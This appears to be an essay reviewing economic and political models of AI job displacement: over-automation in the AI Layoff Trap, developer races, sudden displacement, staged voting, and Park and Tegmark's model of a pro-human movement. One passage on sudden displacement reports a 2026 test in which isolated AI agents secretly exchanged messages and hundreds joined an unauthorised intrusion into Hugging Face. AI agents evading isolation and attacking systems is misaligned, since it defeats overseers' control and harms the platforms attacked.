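An employer who uses AI to hold down pay or cut jobs saves money, but workers are also customers, mostly of other firms. If enough employers do this, people may have less to spend at all of their firms. This is a difficulty for the disempowerment argument, because employers who stand to lose customers seem to have a reason to hold back. One answer is that competition leads firms to over-automate, meaning that they automate beyond the level that would maximize their joint profit.

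### Many small decisions

A translation agency decides whether AI should draft next month's product manuals. If that saves money, the agency may try contracts next and then marketing texts. Each step is too small to affect the demand for translations noticeably, and nobody decides how many translators there should be in total.

Competition adds to the pressure, because an agency that pays people for first drafts has higher costs than one that automates them, and may lose clients to it. Its owner may dislike where the trade is heading and still conclude that refusing to automate would only send the work to rivals. John Ganz, writing in the newsletter Unpopular Front in August 2026, compares this with Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on. He imagines a benevolent boss who lays off some staff because otherwise the firm would fail and everyone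 would lose their job.

Employers may also automate to catch up with a rival that has announced job cuts, even if AI has not saved that rival any money. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argues that some companies blame AI for job cuts because investors prefer that explanation to weak demand or past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). The management professor Peter Cappelli told the magazine about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announce to lift their share price and never carry out.

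### The AI Layoff Trap

In March 2026 the economists Falk and Tsoukalas published a model of over-automation called the AI Layoff Trap. In it, identical firms in one industry each choose what share of their tasks to automate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | Varies |
| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | Chosen by the firm |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
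| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, for example through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | How fast the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more | 1 |

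When a firm automates one task, a worker loses a wage of 1 and recovers 0.3, which leaves her 0.7 poorer. She would have spent half of that 0.7 on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of ℓ = 0.35. The industry's N firms share its sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N in sales, which is 0.07 if there are five firms.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Automating the next task costs kα, where α is the share of tasks already automated, so with k = 1 a firm that has automated half its tasks pays 0.5. If it is one of five firms, it saves 0.7, pays 0.5 and loses 0.07 in sales, so it gains 0.13. The other four firms lose 0.28 between them, which leaves the industry 0.15 worse off. The firm still automates the task because its rivals bear that 0.28 loss.

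Each firm stops when the next task would gain it nothing:

α chosen by each firm = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

α that is best for all firms = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, so it grows with the number of firms. The table shows the results for the example. The profit gain is measured relative to a world without AI and averaged over all tasks, including those that people still do. Workers' income includes what displaced workers recover, and would be 1 without AI.

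| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.006 | 0.52 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

With very many firms, lost sales and the cost of integrating AI cancel out the entire saving from automation. Owners end up no richer than without AI, while workers lose almost half their income. When the number of firms rises from one to five, the extra automation costs owners 0.039 per task and workers 0.196, about five times as much.

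The level of automation that is best for all firms together still hurts workers, who lose about a quarter of their income even when a single firm controls the industry. If a government valued a dollar of workers' income at even half as much as a dollar of profit, the best level of automation in this example would be zero.

The problem is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task instead of 0.3, so automating a task saves only 0.2 while the industry still loses 0.35 in sales. The five firms would do best jointly if none of them automated. But each firm bears only 0.07 of the lost sales, so it still gains 0.13 from automating a task that has no integration cost. If no task had an integration cost, every firm would automate everything and end up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by automating,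 regardless of what the others do.

Firms in the basic model automate more than suits them jointly even if they understand the situation and do not fear their rivals. An agreement to automate less would be fragile. If four of the five firms in the main example agreed to maximise their combined profit, each would automate 42% of its tasks and gain 0.044 per task, twice as much as without the agreement. The fifth firm would automate 63% and gain 0.081, so each of the four would be tempted to leave. Firms would also find it hard to detect cheating, because they can't easily observe how much a rival has automated. Of the policies that Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task removes the excess automation completely.

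### How much depends on the assumptions

Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions, starting with fixed wages. If automation pushes wages down, people become cheaper relative to AI, and firms automate less. With a wage of 0.8, for example, the five firms would automate 44% of tasks, while the best level for them jointly would be 22%. The gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 22. But this improvement comes from lower wages, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about workers' bargaining power.

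The basic model also leaves out what owners do with their profits. If owners spent half of them on the industry's products, the same share that workers spend, the five firms would automate about 58% of tasks instead of 63%. With very many firms the figure would stay at 70%, because each firm would still get back almost none of the spending it created.

The problem gets worse if AI produces more per task than a person, rather than the same amount as in the basic model. A firm that automates can then also take customers from its rivals, so firms fear falling behind, which they don't in the basic model. Suppose AI produces 20% more per task, and buyers other than the industry's own workers spend 1 per task. The five firms would then automate about 80% of tasks, although the best level for them jointly would still be 35%. The extra automation doesn't help them jointly because they can't all take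 customers from one another.

Falk and Tsoukalas kept the assumption that all firms are identical. A large firm bears more of the lost sales, so it should automate less. If one firm had 60% of the market and four others had 10% each, the same reasoning would give 49% automation at the large firm and about 67% at the small ones. The industry-wide figure would be 56%, compared with 63% for five equal firms. The model therefore predicts more over-automation in industries with many small firms, such as translation, than in those dominated by a few large ones.

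The most questionable assumption is that the economy has only one sector. Falk and Tsoukalas think this leads them to understate the problem, since people who lose their jobs also buy less from other industries. But money that leaves one industry may also go to another, and the model leaves this out. In the example, workers spend half their wages elsewhere, and the 0.3 that a firm pays for AI becomes income for developers, chipmakers and the people who build data centres.

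Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) makes the same objection to a Citrini Research essay that imagined AI layoffs causing an economic crisis by 2028. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the difference would go to owners, who would spend some of it and save the rest, which would finance investment. Cheaper services would also leave customers with more money for other things. This is a good reply to the idea that the lost income disappears, but it does not rule out a recession, because people may save more than firms want to invest. Economic Forces accepts that downward spirals sometimes happen.

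In the basic version of the model, the industry makes as many goods as before, and their price falls until customers with less money can buy them all. Buyers therefore gain part of what owners lose. Falk and Tsoukalas measure income in money, and acknowledge that with more productive AI this understates what consumers gain from lower prices. So the model gives good reason to think that firms in one industry can harm each other by automating, but it doesn't show that society as a whole gets poorer.

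Workers could lose a lot even if demand did not collapse. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the whole US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but the extreme one shows that the disempowerment argument does not depend on over-automation. Owners in a booming economy would have even less reason to limit automation than owners in the Layoff Trap.

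Much also depends on η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover. If they moved into better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and automation would increase spending. Competing firms would then automate too little, because most of the extra sales would go to rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas think η is below 1 because workers laid off in the past suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. But that evidence covers only laid-off workers, and sales depend on everyone's pay. A laid-off copywriter may never recover her income even as electricians earn more by wiring data centres.

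By contrast, *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) presents a model in which firms may train AI too slowly. The employer needs workers to teach an AI their job. An employee normally has a reason to work hard because she could lose a job that pays more than she would get elsewhere. If the job will end anyway once the AI has learned it, dismissal is a weaker threat, and the firm has to pay her more. Firms that pay only wages may therefore train AI more slowly than would be efficient. A bonus for completing the training could remove the delay, as long as workers trusted the firm to pay it.

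Workers can also refuse to cooperate. In April 2026 Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data for its AI. It was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees believed they were training their replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme, and according to Gans and Landry, Meta had scaled it back by June. Refusing to cooperate gives workers some bargaining power, but only while the AI still has something to learn from them.

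### No sign of missing customers yet

Nobody has shown that AI layoffs are reducing firms' sales. Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence would be falling profits in an industry during mass layoffs, and that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this pattern.

The ADP payroll data support them, since the gap among young workers amounts to less than 1% of all jobs in the sample. If those workers recovered 30% of their lost wages, total pay would be at most about 0.6% lower, and probably less because young people earn less than average. Ordinary changes in the economy would hide an effect of that size. The record-low labour share in 2026 also means that owners are receiving an unusually large share of business income, which doesn't suggest that they are being harmed, although particular industries could still be in trouble.

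Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Banks are especially useful because regulators require them to report so much. Falling profits alone would not prove much, because when every firm in a competitive industry adopts a cheaper method, customers usually get most of the benefit through lower prices, even if nobody has lost a job. A better test would be whether sales fall most where the laid-off workers used to spend their money.

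### The race among developers

Companies that build AI face a different kind of competition from employers that use it. An employer who automates a task saves the same amount whatever other employers do. A developer's return depends much more on its rivals, because it has to spend heavily before it can sell a model, and customers may switch to a better one within months. Unpopular Front applies the economist James Crotty's term "competitively coerced investment" to AI. A company may invest even if it thinks a technology is overhyped or expects the whole industry to build too much capacity, because staying out looks riskier.

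Economic Forces points out that the largest cloud companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Fear of rivals could explain this spending, but the companies might invest just as much without competitors if they expected enough demand.

The price of AI connects the two races. When developers compete, c falls, and employers save more on each automated task. If c fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the five firms would automate 83% of tasks instead of 63%. A monopoly developer might charge 0.6, and the firms would then automate only 33%. A monopoly in AI could therefore slow displacement, though it would also give one company a lot of power.

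Developers might find it easier than employers to agree on restraint, because there are far fewer of them. An employer in the Layoff Trap gains by automating even if everyone else holds back. A developer that races mainly because it fears its rivals might gladly slow down if it were sure they would too. This may be why OpenAI's leaders proposed in November that developers agree on limits. But some developers may want to get ahead whatever the others do. Governments may also be unwilling to let their companies slow down because, as Unpopular Front notes, countries fear falling behind each other.

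### When displacement would be sudden

Even if employers make only small decisions, many people could lose their jobs at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two ways AI could take over an industry. Firms that employ both people and AI could gradually replace people with AI. Or firms run entirely by AI could drive all the firms staffed by people out of business at about the same time by becoming cheaper than them.

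Imas and colleagues give an example with coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who have the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills, and its weaker skill holds it back. They therefore combine the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is close to the lower score when the two are far apart. A coder working alone gets 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and gets 5. An AI that scores 4 on both skills gets 4, which beats every individual but not the team.

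The other ability that matters is coordination, which determines how large a firm can grow before its members get in each other's way. Human specialists in the example do best in firms of six, where each produces about 13.8 units. AI systems that coordinate better can form larger firms and divide the work more finely. At a coordination score of about 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the specialists, the best AI firm has roughly 11 copies and produces about as much per copy as the human firm does per person. In this version of the example, running a copy costs the same as the lowest wage people will accept. So once the AI's score rises slightly above that level, human firms can't compete, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

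In the gradual case, AI coordinates well, at 0.96, and works alongside people in the same firm. As its score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.3, the number of human specialists in the firm falls steadily from about 4.6 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). People lose all the work in both cases, but here they lose it gradually.

How displacement happens depends on whether firms do better by mixing people and AI. If each makes up for the other's weaknesses, mixed firms do best and displacement is gradual. If one is better at both the tasks and coordination, adding the other tends to make the firm perform worse. People and AI then work in separate firms, and the all-human firms can fail at the same time. An industry can move from the first case to the second as AI coordination improves, so a slow decline in jobs would not mean that the remaining ones are safe.

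Falling pay with steady employment could, however, be an early sign of sudden displacement. In the simplest version of the sudden case, with one type of human worker, the wage equals the cost of an AI copy multiplied by the ratio of a person's output in a human firm to a copy's output in an AI firm. If people produce 25% more, they earn 25% more than a copy costs. As AI firms improve, this ratio falls, so pay drops before the jobs go, as in the bargaining models.

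Employment evidence so far looks more like the gradual case. Firms have mostly kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. Imas and colleagues think today's AI systems still coordinate badly, and cite research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. But they also describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 where about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of control, and it suggests that agents can already coordinate in large numbers, though in this case not on their assigned work.

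Freelancers are closer to the sudden case, since each is in effect a one-person human firm that a client can drop altogether. Yet demand for freelance writing fell after ChatGPT's release but did not disappear. Clients differ in what they need and how soon they try something new, so even this kind of replacement happens gradually. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives another reason to expect slow change. In its model, automation grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so if it rose by ten percentage points between year 1 and year 10, the next ten points would take until year 100. When data from one task help to automate others, the level of automation changes but its long-run speed does not.

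Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts, and their model leaves out much that would delay a collapse, such as long contracts and regulation. Even so, the model weakens the claim that displacement must come in small steps. Even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, as tests on text-based tasks suggest, an industry could lose most of its jobs quickly once AI firms become cheaper. Industries would probably reach that point in different years, so displacement across the economy could still come in stages. But each stage could displace a whole occupation, including the senior staff who have mostly been unaffected so far.

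## How displacement in stages divides the people affected

If most voters stood to lose from automation, they could vote to restrict it. But a majority for restricting it may never form if people benefit from each stage of automation until they lose their own jobs. A simple voting example shows how this could happen even if nobody misleads the voters.

### Five groups, five votes

Suppose a country has five equally large groups of workers: translators, illustrators, bookkeepers, programmers and lawyers. AI becomes able to do their work in that order, and each time the country votes on whether to allow it. Each worker in an automated occupation loses 10 units, and everyone else gains 2 through cheaper services. If a vote fails, automation stops for good.

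If each group considers only the current vote, a majority approves every step. With one vote per group, the translators lose the first vote 4–1. They then vote with the majority to automate illustration, since they have already lost their own work and would like cheaper pictures. After four votes, the lawyers have gained 8 and each of the other groups has lost 4. In the last vote, the lawyers lose 10 and the others gain 2 each, so all five groups end up 2 worse off than at the start. If the government had put the whole package to a single vote, all five would have rejected it.

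This result depends on each step taking 10 from one group and giving the other four a total of only 8. If each of those four gained 3 instead of 2, the votes would be the same, but all five groups would end up 2 better off. We can therefore learn very little from majority support for each step about whether people benefit from the whole package.

Now suppose voters know the order of the votes and think ahead. Their vote on translation depends on what would follow, so they have to reason backwards from the last vote.

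| Vote on automating | Who loses their work if it passes | Gains and losses from then on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Lawyers | Lawyers −10, others +2 | Passes 4–1 |
| Programming | Programmers, then lawyers | These two −8, others +4 | Passes 3–2 |
| Bookkeeping | Bookkeepers, programmers and lawyers | These three −6, others +6 | Fails 2–3 |
| Illustration | Illustrators only, because the next vote fails | Illustrators −10, others +2 | Passes 4–1 |
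| Translation | Translators, then illustrators | These two −8, others +4 | Passes 3–2 |

If the bookkeepers lost their work, three displaced groups would have nothing more to lose from automation, and they would form a majority for it. The programmers and lawyers therefore vote with the bookkeepers to stop the process while they still can. Because everyone can foresee this, automating illustration looks safe to everyone except the illustrators. The illustrators know they are next, so they side with the translators at the first vote, but the other three groups outvote them. The translators and illustrators each end up losing 8, and the others each gain 4.

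Foresight protects the last three of the five groups from displacement, but not the first two. The people who stop the process act to protect themselves, and they stop it at the last point when they still have enough votes to do so.

The example also assumes that displaced people vote to automate everyone else's work because they want cheaper services. They might vote against it, out of solidarity or anger. Automation would then stop after two groups even if voters were short-sighted, because the votes would go 4–1, 3–2 and 2–3. So all five groups lose their work only if voters are short-sighted and displaced people keep voting for more automation.

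### Layoffs approved by shifting majorities

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 1990s, when Eastern European governments wanted to make state industries more productive and expected large layoffs. In *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, Dewatripont and Roland (1992) modelled a government that needs workers to approve redundancies and harder work. They showed that, by threatening to make other proposals later, the government can win a majority for a plan that hurts the majority over time. A group that expects to be in the minority later accepts a loss now, and the government uses that group's votes against another group.

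Suppose a factory has equal numbers of welders, fitters and clerks, and the government proposes a plan under which each welder would lose 3, each clerk would lose 5 and the fitters would lose nothing. The welders and clerks could vote it down together. But the welders expect that if they do, next year's plan will take 6 from each of them, and the fitters and clerks will vote for it. So the welders vote to accept the loss of 3, and the plan passes even though two of the three groups lose from it.

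This requires someone who chooses what to propose and when. Nobody does this for AI across the whole economy, but a single employer can. A newspaper could ask its reporters to accept AI-written sports reports now, which would eliminate several jobs on the sports desk, and hint that it will outsource the whole newsroom if they refuse. Dewatripont and Roland's model therefore fits bargaining within a company better than it fits the spread of AI from one occupation to another.

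Displacing workers in stages can also limit the cost of compensating them. In Dewatripont and Roland's *The virtues of gradualism and legitimacy in the transition*, the government pays workers to leave but doesn't know who has good opportunities elsewhere. If paying everyone enough would strain the budget too much, the best plan is to restructure gradually. In the five-group example, the winners from each step could not fully compensate the losers, because the winners gain 8 in total and the losers lose 10. If the winners had to pay full compensation, they would vote against every step. If each winning group gained 3, together they could pay the full 10 and have 2 left.

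The same tactic can help a good policy pass. Wei (1997), in *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, showed that a majority may block a beneficial reform introduced all at once but accept it in stages, because stages can split the opposition. A divided opposition is therefore not evidence that a change is harmful. Wei also found that when either approach could win approval, introducing the whole reform at once often has more support and is more efficient.

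*On the Political Economy of Labor Market Flexibility* offers the closest match to the employment evidence on AI. It models a government that wants to raise employment by making the labour market more flexible. People with jobs vote down a complete reform but accept a two-tier system, which typically gives new employees weaker protection while existing employees keep theirs. Once that system is established, support gradually builds for further reform. Existing employees who foresee this will accept less change at the outset.

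US employers seem to have produced something similar without a vote, by hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations while keeping experienced staff. Experienced staff have little immediate reason to object. If the model applies, their position will become harder to defend as they retire and fewer of the remaining workers benefit from protecting it. But the comparison is loose, because a young person who never gets hired does not join a second tier at the firm and may never vote in its union.

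### When people don't know who will lose

In the examples so far, people can identify the next group to lose. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) showed that uncertainty about who will lose can block even changes that would benefit most people.

In one of their examples, scaled here to 100 people, 40 work in a sector that a reform would help and 60 in a sector it would hurt. Twenty of the 60 would move successfully into the better sector, so the reform would leave 60 people better off by 0.2 each and 40 worse off by 0.2 each. If everyone knew their own fate, it would pass 60–40. But none of the 60 knows who the 20 will be, so each expects to lose about 0.07 on average. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails.

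Voters can also pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose only 10 people start in the favoured sector, and of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose about 0.07. Because none of the 90 knows who will gain, each expects a small gain, and the reform passes unanimously. Once the 70 find out that they have lost, they can repeal it at the next vote. If voters reject a reform, they never learn how they would have fared, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo, even if voters are rational and don't mind risk.

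They use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms but became the reforms' strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed them. Some people who now expect to lose from AI could change their minds in the same way.

The five groups' votes also depend on whether they know which occupation AI will reach first. If they voted before anyone knew, each group would have a one-in-five chance of losing 10 and a four-in-five chance of gaining 2, for an expected loss of 0.4, so all five would vote against automating even one occupation. Once they learn that translation is first, four of the five vote for it.

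Knowing who comes after the translators makes less difference. Suppose people know only that a majority will stop the process after two occupations. Each of the other four groups then gains 2 from the first step and has a one-in-four chance of being next. Their expected gain is 2 − 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 1, so they vote to automate translation, and one of them then loses its own work. A general warning about AI may therefore unite people more than news that it can now do one particular job.

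Fernandez and Rodrik's reform needs a majority before anything changes, but an employer can normally start using AI without asking voters. A restriction on AI does need a majority, so the bias towards the status quo favours displacement if people are unsure whether they would gain from the restriction.

Unlike rejecting a trade reform, waiting to restrict AI reveals who loses from it, so support for a restriction could grow over time, but it could also come too late. Ciccone's 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform*, published under the same title, showed that uncertainty need not create a bias against reform in their model. Workers may support a reform that they would have rejected had they known what it would cost them. Once they have paid to move into the sector that gains from the reform, they want to keep the reform. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has spent two years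 retraining to run AI systems might vote against a ban that she would have welcomed at the start.

### Park and Tegmark's contest between two movements

Park and Tegmark model the politics as a long contest between two movements. The pro-human movement wants to restrict AI to uses that augment people rather than replace them, and the AI replacement movement opposes such restrictions. They divide the pro-human movement into m parts and its opponent into n parts, so a larger number means a less united movement.

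We can picture the parts as countries in a row, with a front line between the two sides. Each battle moves the front by one country. The pro-human movement wins when it has taken all n of its opponent's countries, and loses when it has lost all m of its own. Mathematicians call this a gambler's ruin problem, because it has the same form as two gamblers betting one coin at a time until one is broke.

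The AI replacement movement has s times the total strength of the pro-human movement. Strength includes money, people, public support and morale, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The odds in a battle equal the ratio of one part's strength to that of the part it faces. If x = sm/n, the pro-human movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + x), and its chance of winning the whole contest is

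q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

When x = 1, so that every battle is even, q is m/(m + n).

Suppose the pro-human movement has a strength of 100 and its opponent has 400, divided into ten parts of 40. If the movement is united, it fights each battle with 100 against 40 and wins 71% of them. If it splits in two, it fights with 50 against 40 and wins 56%. If it splits in three, it fights with about 33 against 40 and wins 45%. Its chance of winning the whole contest is lower than its chance of winning a single battle, because it needs to get ten battles ahead before losing its own ground.

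| Opponent's relative strength (n = 10) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| s = 2 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| s = 4 | 60.0% | 38.7% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The movement clearly does best united when its opponent is four times as strong, but does best in four parts when the opponent is only equally strong. Division has one advantage in the model, which is that a movement in four parts loses the contest only when it falls four battles behind, while a united movement loses as soon as it falls one behind. When the opponent is weak, each part can win most of its battles alone, so these extra chances are worth more than the strength gained by uniting.

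Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever s is large enough, and that the chance of winning falls towards zero as the movement splits into more and more parts. They don't state the threshold for s, but the formula gives about 2.5 when there are ten opposing parts.

An extension of the model adds a randomness parameter R, which sets how much luck matters. It replaces x with x^(1/R) in both formulas, and the results above use R = 1. As R grows, each battle becomes closer to a coin toss, and having more parts to lose helps more. At R = 10 and s = 4, the movement has a 14% chance if united and 23% if split into five parts. Another parameter gives an advantage or disadvantage to the side fighting on its own ground. The proof still holds with both additions, but the opponent may have to be much stronger before unity is best.

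### When it pays to unite

Members of the pro-human movement then decide whether to unite, which would reduce the number of parts in the movement from m₀ to m₁. Each member loses c once if they unite. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit b in every later period, whether or not they united. Members discount the future at a rate r, so a benefit one period from now is worth e^(−r) times as much as one today. All the future benefits together are worth b/(e^r − 1) today.

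Uniting raises the chance of winning by Δq = q(m₁) − q(m₀). It is worth the cost to a member if

(b/c) · Δq / (e^r − 1) > 1

If the movement's two parts unite when s = 4 and n = 10, Δq is 0.213. With periods of one year, a patient member with r = 0.05 values a benefit next year at 95% of its value today, while an impatient member with r = 1 values it at only 37%. If uniting costs €1,000, the patient member will support it if they expect victory to bring more than €240 a year (b/c above 0.24). The impatient member would need to expect more than €8,000 a year (b/c above 8).

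The formula also suggests that a badly divided movement should not unite in small steps. At s = 4, going from five parts to four raises the chance of winning by only 0.7 percentage points, so a patient member needs b/c above 7.6. Going straight from five parts to one raises it by almost 60 points, and b/c needs to be only 0.09. This is the reverse of the five-group example, in which people accept small steps but would reject the whole package. But the comparison assumes that a complete merger costs each member no more than a partial one, which seems unlikely when organisations have different leaders, budgets and aims.

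### Five reasons to wait

Park and Tegmark use the condition to define five traits that make people wait instead of uniting. The formulas for these traits are more reliable than the text, which swaps m and n in one place and says in another that a low r makes members refuse to unite, when a high r does.

A myopic member has a high r, so she gives little weight to the later benefits of victory. A naive member underestimates b relative to c, perhaps because she doesn't believe AI could do her job. A collaborationist thinks b is negative, meaning she believes she would be better off if the AI replacement movement won. She would refuse to help even if uniting required no sacrifice from her.

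Defeatist and complacent members misjudge their opponent's strength. A defeatist thinks the opponent is so strong that the movement will lose even if it unites, and a complacent member thinks the opponent is so weak that the movement will win without uniting. The table shows how a patient member's decision depends on how strong she believes the opponent is, when the choice is between two parts and one.

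| Believed strength (s) | Chance of winning in two parts | Chance of winning united | b/c needed to support unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.0% | 80.0% | None is enough |
| 3 | 64.1% | 70.0% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 38.7% | 60.0% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 5.6% | 40.1% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.57 |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.05% | 105 |

People are most willing to unite when they think the opponent is strong but beatable, so warnings about AI can backfire if they make it seem unbeatable. Someone whose estimate of the opponent's strength, s, rises from 3 to 6 becomes more willing to help, but someone whose estimate rises from 6 to 20 gives up. Park and Tegmark explain complacency by saying that unity makes almost no difference against a very weak opponent. By their formula, however, a complacent member has a stronger reason to refuse, because she thinks uniting would lower the movement's chances.

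The names of the five traits imply that people who wait are mistaken, but the formula gives the same result whether their beliefs are true or false. A retired woman with no job to lose may be right that cheap AI services would benefit her, yet she would count as a collaborationist. If the opponent is in fact 20 times as strong, a defeatist's belief is accurate. Park and Tegmark do distinguish between perceived and actual values, and they assume throughout that AI is a serious threat. A reader who doubts this could accept their mathematics and still think that many people who wait are being sensible.

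### What the model leaves out

Park and Tegmark assume that the movement can unite only if every member agrees. This assumption rules out free riding, the usual obstacle to collective action, in which people leave the effort to others and benefit anyway. Because a single refusal prevents unity, nobody can stay out and still benefit from it.

Most real movements can go ahead without any one person. Suppose 1,000 illustrators could form an association, and each one who joined would add a thousandth of the 0.213 rise in the chance of winning. A self-interested illustrator would then join only if b/c were above 240, rather than 0.24. If membership cost €1,000, winning would have to bring her more than €240,000 a year.

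An alliance that needs every member to agree is also fragile. If each of the 1,000 illustrators were 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. The model's assumption that everyone must agree is more reasonable if the members are a few unions or professional bodies, each of which can decide whether to join. But then the model explains little about how these organisations persuade their own members to contribute.

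People may fail to unite even when unity is in everyone's interest. Park and Tegmark ask whether anyone would want to back out if all the others supported unity, but they don't consider what happens if everyone expects the others to refuse. In that case, one person's support changes nothing. Everyone refusing is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, however large the benefit of unity.

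In the model, members contribute only if they all agree, so someone who expects to gain from unity risks nothing by supporting it. Real organisers usually have to spend time and money before they know whether others will follow. Suppose a patient member with b/c = 1 has to contribute c in advance. She should do so only if there is at least a 24% chance that everyone else will too. If ten others decide independently, each would have to be at least 87% likely to join, and with 1,000 others, each would have to be about 99.9% likely. People may therefore fail to unite because they don't trust one another to act, even if none has any of the five traits.

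The formula also leaves out when each member would lose their work. Park and Tegmark describe a front line that moves from current victims to the most vulnerable future victims, but in the payoffs every member starts to benefit immediately after victory. A lawyer who expects to be safe for three more years would benefit later than a translator who is already losing work. A three-year delay raises the b/c she needs from 0.24 to 0.28 at r = 0.05, and from 8 to about 160 at r = 1. Staged displacement therefore gives impatient people a much stronger reason to wait, while hardly discouraging patient people from helping.

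However, workers can lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs, so the lawyer may have a reason to help the translator now. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, counts algorithmic monitoring as one such early loss. The line between people already displaced and those not yet displaced would then matter less than the model's interpretation suggests.

The model's battles only loosely represent politics. In the model, a united movement that loses its first battle loses the whole contest, but a union federation that loses a court case can still lobby for a new law. A single law can also protect many occupations at once. Members may agree that something should be done but want different remedies, such as compensation, retraining or a ban. *Meeting the Coming Wave* cites research in which workers at risk of automation tended to support compensation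 but not necessarily social investment, such as education and training. The model includes only one goal, so it cannot represent a compromise that satisfies some members and leads them to leave the movement.

Each side's strength also stays the same throughout. If displacement takes away people's bargaining power, as in the wider argument, the pro-human movement should get weaker with each group that loses its work. Including this effect would strengthen the case for acting early. But displaced people might have more time and a stronger reason to campaign, and each wave of job losses could bring in new supporters.

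The biggest practical problem is that nobody has measured s. Park and Tegmark think it is high because AI companies have so much funding and their AI systems keep improving. But better AI systems don't automatically bring votes, and a popular cause can sometimes defeat a richer opponent. With ten opposing parts, unity is the best strategy at s = 4 but not at s = 2, so campaigners would need to know s before they could use the model to decide whether to merge their organisations.

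The pro-human movement's chance of winning also depends on how many parts its opponent is split into. If the movement is united and s = 4, splitting the opponent in two lowers that chance from 20% to 14%, because each half is still twice as strong as the whole movement and now both have to lose. The chance is 27% against five parts and 80% against twenty. Rivalry among AI companies therefore helps their opponents in this model once it divides the companies into enough parts, whereas in *The AI Layoff Trap* competition among employers makes over-automation worse.

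Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together. If a dozen rival developers funded the same campaign against a law, they would act almost as a single group in the political contest over it, even while undercutting one another's prices.

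## Whether people divide as the model predicts

Park and Tegmark support their model with three military campaigns, two industry publicity campaigns and a collection of remarks by AI leaders. They call this preliminary corroboration, but it is weak even by that standard, because they picked cases in which the divided side lost and did not look for cases in which a divided side won or a united side lost. Survey experiments are a better test, because researchers can change what people believe about AI and see whether this makes them more willing to act.

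### Wars, litter and plastic

In Italy in 1796–97, Napoleon's 38,000 troops beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by defeating one army and then the other. The Ottoman Empire split its field armies in the First Balkan War of 1912–13 and lost them one after another. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support one another.

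Dividing an enemy can work, but we can't tell from these battles how much it matters. With the model's randomness parameter R at 1, splitting Napoleon's opponents into two equal armies raises his chance of winning only from 42% to 46%. With R at 0.1, where the larger force wins nearly every battle, the same split raises it from 4% to 98%. His victory is consistent with both values of R. It is also unclear how to count the parts of a side. The Balkan League, which beat the Ottomans, was an alliance of four states, so the divided side won if we count governments.

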